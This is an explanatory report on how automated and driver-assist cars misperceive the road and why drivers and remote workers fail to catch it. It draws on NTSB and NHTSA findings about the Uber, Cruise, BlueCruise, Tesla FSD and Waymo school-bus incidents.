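| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; history lost; one-second suppression of braking begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
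| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Automation disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | SUV hits the woman at about 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | | Brakes |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, and the system reported no faults. The radar estimated her speed, but 0.4 seconds later the lidar registered an unknown object, which the software treated as new, with no history or speed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software then alternated between two wrong predictions. Just after a change of label, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label stayed the same, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist might. Neither prediction put her in front of the SUV, and the software never predicted that she would walk straight across.

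The NTSB traced this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber relied on its operators to notice such pedestrians, whom the software could not predict. Its training course taught operators to scan for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

By the time the software detected an emergency, the SUV was only about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber defined an emergency as one that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added this pause because of concerns about false alarms. The operator got no alert when the pause began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the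 collision after the pause, the software would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

Even without the pause, those limits would have made the collision very hard to avoid. At the permitted rate of change, the SUV needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Police calculated that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in roughly 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have just avoided hitting the woman, if the brakes had responded instantly. Four seconds earlier, gentle braking would have been enough, but the software then classified her as a static object outside the SUV's path.

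Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The companies said the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the disabled system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

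An attentive operator would very likely have seen the woman. She becomes visible in the dashcam footage only about two seconds before impact, but investigators found that visibility at the site was much better than it appears in the footage. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the SUV could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres), about ten seconds away at the speed of the crash. The officer was driving at 5 mph and expected someone to be there, so an operator would probably have seen the woman from a shorter distance. Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

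Uber then changed both its vehicles and its testing rules. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause, let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in each test vehicle and limited testing to 25 mph.

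Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is weak evidence about other crashes, because the developers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but this finding covered only speeds up to 25 mph. The company had introduced the pause for a car that drove at 45 mph, a speed at which unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous.

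### The Cruise crash

Five years later, on 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco classified a pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute and then lost track of where she was. The car, operated by General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, was travelling beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan struck the pedestrian, who had stopped in its lane while crossing against the signal, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath.

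Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise commissioned to conduct a technical review of the crash, found that the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them (Cruise, 2024). However, the planning software considered only whether either would cross the Cruise car's own path. A driver who saw the same thing might have slowed down before anything entered their lane.

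The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the Cruise software began to lose track of her, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The software sent the command to brake 0.25 seconds before impact because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead. The car hit her at 18.6 mph.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced together the timelines in the company's reports. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he argues that the car in effect stopped accounting for a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. A person would not assume the pedestrian was gone just because they were hard to see for a second.

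Koopman and Exponent differ over whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, would have prevented the collision. Koopman takes this as proof that the car had time to stop, which is true only if the software had commanded the brakes the instant she landed or had anticipated the danger earlier. No human driver reacts instantly, but developers claim fast reactions as one of the main advantages of automated cars, and this car had more than two seconds' warning from the Nissan.

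The car's response to the impact is harder to defend. Its software selected a response based on where the car had been hit, which it inferred from the tracking data just before contact. By then, the lidars supplying this data could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but this side impact triggered a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and searched for another.

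The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped again because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

Cruise's software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. Better classification would not have prevented the dragging, because after a collision the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so inspecting the car for broken parts would not have revealed the danger. Exponent also acknowledged that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on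 without checking.

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, affecting 950 vehicles according to NHTSA. In the recall filing, the company said its cars might pull over when they should stay still, including after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

### Cars that do not register that they cannot see

In fog, a driver can see that the road ahead is hidden, but a camera system may detect no objects, just as it would on a clear, empty road. To tell these situations apart, the software needs a separate check on image quality, based on signs such as low contrast, saturation or missing lane markings. If that check misses the problem, nothing prompts the car to slow down or warn the driver.

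*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of the company STATE16, defines a silent failure as going ahead with an action that is unsafe in the actual situation, or doing so without enough evidence that the action is safe. Under the second condition, a car that drives at full speed into fog has failed even if the road turns out to be empty.

The same review gives a formula for the clear distance that a moving machine needs:

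stopping distance = v·τ + v² / (2a) + margin

Here v is speed, τ is the delay before braking begins, and a is the braking rate. For a car at 30 metres per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the distance is 15 + 64 = 79 metres, plus the margin. If fog cuts the distance at which the cameras can reliably detect a stopped car to 50 metres, the car is going too fast to stop within that distance. Handing over to the driver takes longer. In its review of the Cruise crash, Exponent put typical human response times to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. At this speed the car travels 60 to 90 metres before the driver begins to brake, so a warning that arrives when the obstacle appears comes too late.

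NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, has this weakness. The agency opened the case in October 2024, after four reported crashes, to assess whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026 it raised the case to an engineering analysis and described the problem as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver (NHTSA, 2026). By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the earlier phase.

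Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency found the software did not warn drivers when sun glare or fog blinded the cameras, and that Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes. An engineering analysis is not a ruling that the cars are defective. In July 2026, the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* still described a recall as a possibility.

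Nine crashes among millions of vehicles are too few to show how often FSD fails in fog, particularly if others went unreported. But investigators could establish a defect in the warning system without that figure, by testing whether the software detects that its view has deteriorated and how much time the driver then has.

### When one model replaces the chain

Some newer systems replace much of the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and speed. Developers call this end-to-end driving, and Tesla adopted it for city streets with version 12 of FSD. The term can also describe a smaller part of the system. Cruise used what Exponent called an end-to-end model for prediction, but kept separate software for perception and planning.

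An end-to-end model can avoid some of the information loss that occurs when one program passes its results to another. It doesn't have to reduce an uncertain shape to "vehicle" or "other", and it doesn't need a rule that erases an object's history when the label changes, so the Tempe failure could not happen in quite the same way. The model can still discard information, but in calculations that nobody wrote as explicit rules. If its training examples included few people pushing bicycles across dark roads, it may handle that situation badly, and engineers couldn't trace the error to a particular line of code.

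It is also harder to find out what an end-to-end model detected. According to Or, these models are black boxes that can propose a confident and plausible action based on a false picture of the world. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second because Uber's software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each step. An end-to-end model need not produce either. Developers can also train it to output labelled objects for engineers to check or for a screen in the car, but the part of the network that steers may not depend on those outputs. The screen could then show a pedestrian while the car drives as though the road were empty, and a driver who checked the screen would wrongly expect the car to brake.

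## Why drivers do not notice or correct what the car misses

With partial driving automation (Level 2), the driver has to catch whatever the car's software gets wrong. This takes five steps, and on a fast road there may be only a few seconds for all of them:

1. Look at the road.
2. Form a reading of it, such as "that car has stopped".
3. Work out the car's reading.
4. Recognise that the two readings conflict.
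5. Brake or steer in time.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how these steps fail. It covers two crashes in early 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In each crash, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact.

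### How each step can fail

On-road studies reviewed by the NTSB found that drivers handled phones and other devices more when a Level 2 system was steering than in manual driving, and took their eyes off the road for longer at a time.

Drivers who are looking at the road can still miss a hazard they don't expect. In a 2019 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people needed only a quarter to just under half a second of road video to detect sudden hazards with 80% accuracy, but half of the clips contained one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of clips, viewers missed 57% of them. Driving on a quiet motorway at night is much more like the second study. A stopped car is also hard to distinguish from a moving one at a distance. The main cue is that the stopped car's image grows as the driver approaches, and a very short glance gives little time to see that.

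It is even harder for drivers to tell what the car has detected. If the car has not slowed down for a stopped vehicle, the software may have missed it, or may be about to brake a little later than the driver would. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who see a hazard and still expect the system to deal with it. These drivers complete the first two steps and fail at the next two.

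Looking away also slows a driver's response to a hazard. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead, just after drivers had looked back at the road. After glances inside the car of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average and did not crash. They were driving manually, so they did not have to consider whether the car was about to brake.

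### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. He was following directions to a charging station, which were displayed on the infotainment screen in the centre of the dashboard. A Honda CR-V had stopped ahead in the middle lane. Investigators never established why, though its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

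The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet (396 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The bulbs and police video suggested that at least some of its rear lights were on, although a driver who had just changed lanes to avoid it did not remember seeing any.

The NTSB treats braking at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) as typically achievable for a car like this on a dry, level road. At that rate, with a two-second reaction time, the Ford needed about 124 metres to stop. The driver therefore had to recognise the danger at least 3.7 seconds before impact, or perhaps slightly later if he steered around the Honda.

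The car twice alerted him to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The second alert left him just over four seconds to recognise that the Honda had stopped. He must have looked up, because the alert ended, but the car's driver-monitoring camera then recorded this sequence over the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Infotainment screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
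| Infotainment screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Infotainment screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road three times, for one second in total. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. The NTSB estimated from the alerts and camera data that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It attributed the crash mainly to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation.

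It is not known what the car detected, because the computer module that should have recorded this saved no data from the crash. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but the car never triggered it. The software may have missed the Honda entirely, or detected something without enough confidence to brake.

Even if the car had detected the obstacle with high confidence, its cruise control might not have slowed it down. To avoid false alarms and phantom braking, Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles, those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Emergency braking is a separate function without that speed limit, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to identify a stationary car under conditions like these. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance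 system, but it does not mention the 65 mph rule. A driver could therefore read the road correctly, know that the car had detected the same obstacle, and still wrongly expect it to slow down.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and both of the other drivers died.

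This time, the module did save a record. It lists what the car's combined camera and radar data identified as the vehicle ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, as recorded |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving vehicle, 233 feet ahead and at least 15 feet to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle, 49 feet ahead |
| 0.2 | Stationary vehicle, 26 feet ahead |
| 0 | Impact; the system had requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds |

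The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. The stationary one was the Elantra, which the system detected with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. Emergency braking required a 5. The camera system had identified no threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from radar.

One second before impact, the car's forward camera saved a small image showing another car about 100 feet ahead in the left lane, with what looks like a person beside it. The data log for that moment lists no vehicle ahead. A driver watching the road would have disagreed with the log. But the log records only the lead vehicle, so it doesn't show what else the software was tracking, and it covers only the last two seconds, which is too short to show how the car's reading developed.

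The missing seconds also make it hard to judge how much time the driver had. The curve and crest of the road allowed a clear view for at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at 71 mph, if no traffic was in the way. But the Genesis may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time. It was already a lane to the right when the record began, and nobody knows when it moved over. With the reaction time and braking used in the San Antonio calculation, a driver at 71 mph would have to recognise the danger at least 3.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. If the Genesis moved over late, even an attentive driver at that speed might have been unable to stop. The NTSB concluded that she had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and start an evasive manoeuvre. That conclusion is much easier to defend for a driver at the speed limit, who would have had nearly eight seconds on the same stretch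 of road.

Alcohol also complicates the case. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit, and tests also found cannabis. She might have missed the stopped cars even if she had been driving manually. Investigators never interviewed her. They inferred that she relied too much on BlueCruise partly from an earlier alert for looking away and what appeared to be a phone in her hand. The San Antonio crash is better evidence of how automation affects a sober driver.

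### What driver monitoring measures

Both cars had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes and head. In both crashes, the monitoring software wrongly classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, but for different reasons.

In San Antonio, the problem was the timer, which triggered an alert after five seconds of continuous looking away but normally restarted after any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. They would be looking away from the road 96% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 160 metres between glances. The timer restarts as if the glance had restored the driver's knowledge of the road, but 0.2 seconds may be too short to tell that a car has stopped. The European New Car Assessment Programme,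 which rates new cars for safety, also counts repeated short glances away and requires two seconds of looking at the road to reset that count.

The monitoring failed in Philadelphia because of the camera's position. It faced the driver from below the top of the steering wheel, so it could measure the direction of her gaze but could not detect an object held between the wheel and the windscreen. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object there. Phone records ruled out a call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone for other uses.

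The NTSB tested this explanation in a parked Mach-E. Investigators matched the seat, steering wheel and posture to the image from the crash and had a man look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system classified him as looking at the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at a marker on top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly classified him as looking at the instruments. He was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, so the match was imperfect, but the test shows she could have used a phone in that position without triggering an alert.

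Cameras are still an improvement on earlier systems, which inferred attention from force on the steering wheel and could not measure where the driver was looking. On the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

But gaze shows only where a driver is looking. The operator in the Tempe crash was watching a phone, which a good gaze monitor could have detected. No gaze monitor can detect whether a driver facing the road has noticed that the car ahead is stationary. A more ambitious system might check whether the driver has looked at each hazard the car detects, but it could not do this for hazards the car has missed, because it has no record of where they are.

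### What drivers expect the car to do

What drivers expect of the automation affects whether they look and whether they wait for it to act. Researchers call these expectations a mental model, which corresponds to the part of a driver's process model that covers the car rather than the road.

Drivers can be wrong about which driving mode or level of automation is active, an error called mode confusion. A driver who believes that a Level 3 system is on may stop watching the road when only Level 2 is running. Modern cars change modes often, which creates many opportunities for this error. In the ten minutes of the San Antonio trip for which Ford has continuous data, the car moved several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it dropped from hands-free to hands-on mode and displayed a message. Each time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel within two seconds,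 so he seems to have understood the difference between those two modes.

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, examined whether a clearer display would prevent such errors. They took 16 drivers onto a highway near Gothenburg in a modified Volvo. Its Level 2 system was real, but a person hidden in the back seat simulated the Level 3 system by driving the car, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Each driver used two displays on a drive of about 45 minutes. The researchers had designed the second to show more explicitly what the car could do and what the driver was currently responsible for. They explained both driving systems beforehand, asked the drivers to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

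Drivers made errors with both displays. Some failed to take a necessary action, some took an action they should not have, and some confused the modes. Novakazi and colleagues concluded that preconceptions about the automation were a major cause. Drivers kept making errors after a briefing, which supports this, but interviews with 16 people cannot show how much each cause contributed. The researchers also did not set out to measure which display worked better, so the second may still have helped.

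*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) combines four studies: an online survey in Germany, Spain, China and the United States, a study of everyday driving, and two Wizard of Oz studies. In the resulting model, earlier experience, beliefs and context shape what drivers notice. If so, a warning light may have little effect on someone who already believes the car can handle the situation. The model describes how such beliefs form, but not how often they lead to crashes.

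Understanding the system does not prevent overreliance either. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB judged that he understood BlueCruise and its limits. The agency suggests that drivers learn through use to trust the automation where it has worked before, such as on a straight road with little traffic. Each uneventful trip gives them another reason to look away but almost no information about how the car responds to a stopped vehicle, because they rarely encounter one.

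The NTSB also says that the driver's unfamiliarity with BlueCruise played no part in the Philadelphia crash. This is harder to accept, because the NTSB says in the same report that investigators could not establish how familiar the driver was with the system.

### Showing drivers the car's reading

One possible remedy is to display what the car has detected, so that drivers can compare it with what they see. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) tested such a display in a driving simulator in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*. The simulated car drove itself along a country road in fog, with 50 metres of visibility, and overtook a slower vehicle four times. Its radar could detect traffic through the fog. The researchers told the 28 participants to press the brake whenever an overtaking manoeuvre made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Braking made the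 car abandon the manoeuvre.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of seven. Two of the groups had a screen showing a bird's-eye view of the road and traffic. One group with the screen and one without it met oncoming traffic. Only the group with both the screen and oncoming traffic could check the screen against cars that emerged from the fog. That group rejected 18% of the overtaking manoeuvres, compared with an average of 68% in the other three groups.

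The screen had no such benefit for participants who met no oncoming cars. They reported less trust and more conflict with the car than those who had no screen. An empty lane on the screen could have meant that the road was clear or that the radar had missed something, and these participants had never seen the radar detect an oncoming vehicle.

Woide and colleagues conclude that systems meant to discourage drivers from intervening should give them information they can verify. But the simulated car never misread the road, so every intervention was unnecessary and more trust was always better. The study does not show whether the same display would help a driver notice that the car had missed an oncoming lorry. The display could make this less likely, because someone who has watched it correctly show several cars may stop checking it, much as a BlueCruise driver may after thousands of miles without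 trouble.

A screen also draws attention away from the road. Eye-tracking data from eight of the participants showed that they looked at the display for about six seconds on average between the announcement of an overtaking manoeuvre and the manoeuvre itself. This was harmless in a simulated Level 4 car. A Level 2 driver who spent that long checking how the car had interpreted the road could miss a hazard, as the San Antonio driver did while reading directions.

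*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a self-driving car reveals its mistakes. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people rode as passengers in a car that announced what it had detected and why it was stopping or turning. Each person took three rides of about four minutes. On one, the announcements were vague, using "vehicle" for everything from a bicycle to a van. On the other two, they were specific but sometimes named the wrong thing, for example calling a pedestrian a cyclist. These errors occurred in 1 of 22 announcements on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other.

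| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, about 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious when half of the specific announcements were wrong than on either of the other rides. They also felt a significantly stronger urge to take over on that ride than on the ride with vague announcements, but the difference in this urge between the two rides with specific announcements could have been due to chance. Using vague announcements to hide errors did not make passengers feel significantly safer.

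The paradox in the title is that openness about errors may frighten passengers for no benefit. This depends on the errors being harmless, as they were by design in Omeiza and colleagues' study. The car drove correctly however badly it labelled things, and passengers could not take over. On a real road, a wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction of where someone will go, as it did in Tempe. Anxiety would then be reasonable, and it might be useful if it led a Level 2 driver to watch the road more closely. Neither simulator study measured that, because neither included an imminent collision.

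Even with a perfect display of what the car had detected, the Ford's driver would also have needed to know that, above 65 mph, cruise control would not brake for a stationary vehicle. A more useful display would show what the car is about to do, such as slow for the vehicle ahead or hold its speed. The driver could then notice a conflict with what they expected before the car failed to brake.

### When the driver overrules the car

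Drivers can also intervene when they should not. In the Mach-E, pressing the accelerator or turning the wheel can override emergency braking, and drivers can switch that braking off for the rest of a trip while still using BlueCruise. An override may also correct an error by the car.

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 drew attention to this possibility. The NTSB's preliminary report found that the accelerator was fully pressed, but it does not show that the driver and the car disagreed about what was on the road. A driver might press the pedal that hard because they see that the road is clear and the car has wrongly slowed down, but also because they mistake the pedal for the brake, have a medical emergency or want to go faster. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know what the car had detected, what it was about to do and where the driver was looking.

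A recorded override is weak evidence that the driver made a decision. In the Philadelphia data, the only override was recorded 0.2 seconds after the impact, when the driver can hardly have been making a judgement about the road.

Whether a car should resist an override depends on which control the driver uses. The case for yielding is strongest when the driver brakes. If the driver sees a stopped car and the software registers an empty lane, as it apparently did in Philadelphia one second before impact, resisting the brake would remove the only protection left. Unnecessary braking has risks, but the car can reduce them without refusing to brake. In the simulator used by Woide and colleagues, pressing the brake cancelled the overtaking manoeuvre, and the automation then pulled in behind the slower vehicle by itself. This also avoids a sudden return to manual control mid-manoeuvre, which Vanderhaegen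 and Carsten warn could cause a crash.

The argument for having the car resist is stronger when the driver accelerates towards something the car has detected with high confidence. If the driver has pressed the wrong pedal, a short delay or a limit on engine power could save a life. If the car is wrong, the driver usually loses only a few seconds. Those seconds can matter, such as when the driver is trying to clear a railway crossing, so the driver needs a way to insist, such as releasing the pedal and pressing it again. The car would also need a high threshold for resisting, because the false alarms that make designers cautious about emergency braking would otherwise cause it to resist drivers who are right to accelerate.

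Steering assistance should let the driver turn the wheel easily. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on Level 2 systems that yield to a small force on the wheel. Cars with these systems follow the lane less precisely, but drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel, so lighter steering would not have helped either BlueCruise driver.

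A car can also resist excessive speed without detecting an obstacle. Some speed-assistance systems push back against the accelerator when the car exceeds the limit, and others cap its speed. The Mach-E had a version that adjusted its cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow up to 20 mph over. The Philadelphia car was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so the feature could not have been on, because even its most permissive setting would have held the car to 65 mph. Holding the car to the posted limit would have given the driver almost three more seconds of clear view, whether or not the software detected the Elantra.

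## When a driverless car asks a remote worker what it is seeing

A robotaxi has no driver to catch what its software misses, but it can request remote assistance from a company worker, who views the road through the car's cameras from another city or country. Unlike a driver supervising a Level 2 car, the worker helps only when the software requests it. If the software misreads the road without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, and the worker has no opportunity to disagree.

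### How a request works

Much of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks request help with problems such as an unusual road closure. If nobody replies, the truck must be able to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

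Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement for its robotaxis. A car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if the software could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available worker certified for that type of question. Nobody watches the cars continuously, so the worker first sees the scene when the request arrives. The worker usually answers and becomes available again within seconds. The software often resolves the question before the answer arrives.

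According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and can rewind the footage. The worker can therefore compare the software's detections with the video.

Sometimes the worker only supplies a fact. If traffic cones stand in an odd pattern, the car may ask which lane they close, and the software then plans its own route. In harder cases, the worker requests a particular lane or draws a path. The software can refuse these suggestions or delay acting on them. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

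The companies differ on whether a worker may go beyond advice and move the vehicle directly, as a remote driver would.

| Company | Usual help from the worker | Can the worker move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Gives information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggests or approves manoeuvres outside the car's normal limits | No |
| Motional | Approves the car's plan or suggests another | No |
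| Nuro | Gives limited, structured input | No |
| Tesla | Gives advice or changes the car's path | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Answers questions or proposes a lane or path | Can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph; by February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training |
| Zoox | Assesses the scene or suggests a path | No |

### The school bus in Austin

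Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

An empty Waymo car coming toward a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and there was no crash.

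The Waymo car was obeying the law until the remote worker answered its question. Waiting for the bus to fold its stop arms would have delayed it by perhaps a minute. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the worker said no.

### Why the wrong answer prevailed

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle, that the lights were off, or that the worker could not see any lights. The software could not determine which from the answer alone. Two separate questions, each with "cannot tell" as a possible reply, would have let the software compare each answer with what the cameras had detected.

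The worker may also have had a poor view. The first three cars passed between the Waymo car and the bus, and could have briefly hidden the lights and stop arms. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a worker who glances at them can see them while they are off. Rewinding the video would help with both problems, but it takes time, and Waymo assesses its workers on handling time as well as correctness.

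The other drivers may also have influenced the worker, though nobody has established that they did. Most people stop for a loading school bus, so a car that drives past one looks like evidence that the bus isn't loading. Four passing cars are much weaker evidence than four independent judgements if each driver was following the one in front, but it would be natural to mistake them for strong evidence. The Waymo car may have added to the problem by setting an example for the driver behind.

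The companies' main safeguard is that the software can reject bad advice. Waymo says in its letter that the software is designed to refuse unsafe paths, and the video with the cyclist shows it doing so when the sensors detect something in the way. On East Oltorf Street, the lane ahead was apparently clear, but the stop arms warned that a child might step into it. The false "No" removed the car's reason for waiting and did not propose a path that the sensor data could contradict.

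Even when workers are nearly always right, a "No" can be wrong fairly often. Suppose, using invented figures, that cars stop and ask this question 1,000 times, that the signals are on in 900 of those cases, and that workers are right 98% of the time. They will wrongly answer "No" in 18 of the 900 cases and rightly answer "No" in 98 of the other 100. About 16% of the "No" answers (18 of 116) would therefore be wrong and would send the car past a loading bus.

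This suggests treating the two answers differently. A car could act on "Yes" immediately, but drive on after a "No" only if a second worker agreed or its own cameras detected that the stop arms had folded. In the invented example, adding a second worker whose errors were independent of the first's would cut the share of wrong "No" answers to about 0.4%. The real gain would be smaller, because both workers would see the same video and could be misled by the same passing cars.

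Extra checks take up remote workers' time, which can run short. The Spokesman-Review reported that when a power cut disabled traffic signals across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent workers what the company called a "concentrated spike" of requests, and some cars stood still for longer than usual while confirming the state of an intersection. A second check that applied only to school buses would add far less work. The bus could also transmit its own status. One such product, reported alongside School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, warns approaching drivers through their vehicles' displays. It would help only near buses that carry the equipment, and only if robotaxis could receive the signal.

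### When the software drove on by itself

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the worker in Novi made that mistake. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a bus that was letting students off, then drove around its front and down its other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

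Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault behind such incidents. The company had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The software had detected the bus well enough to yield to it, but wrongly judged that the car needed to move out of its way.

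Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 of its driving systems, all of which already had the new software. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

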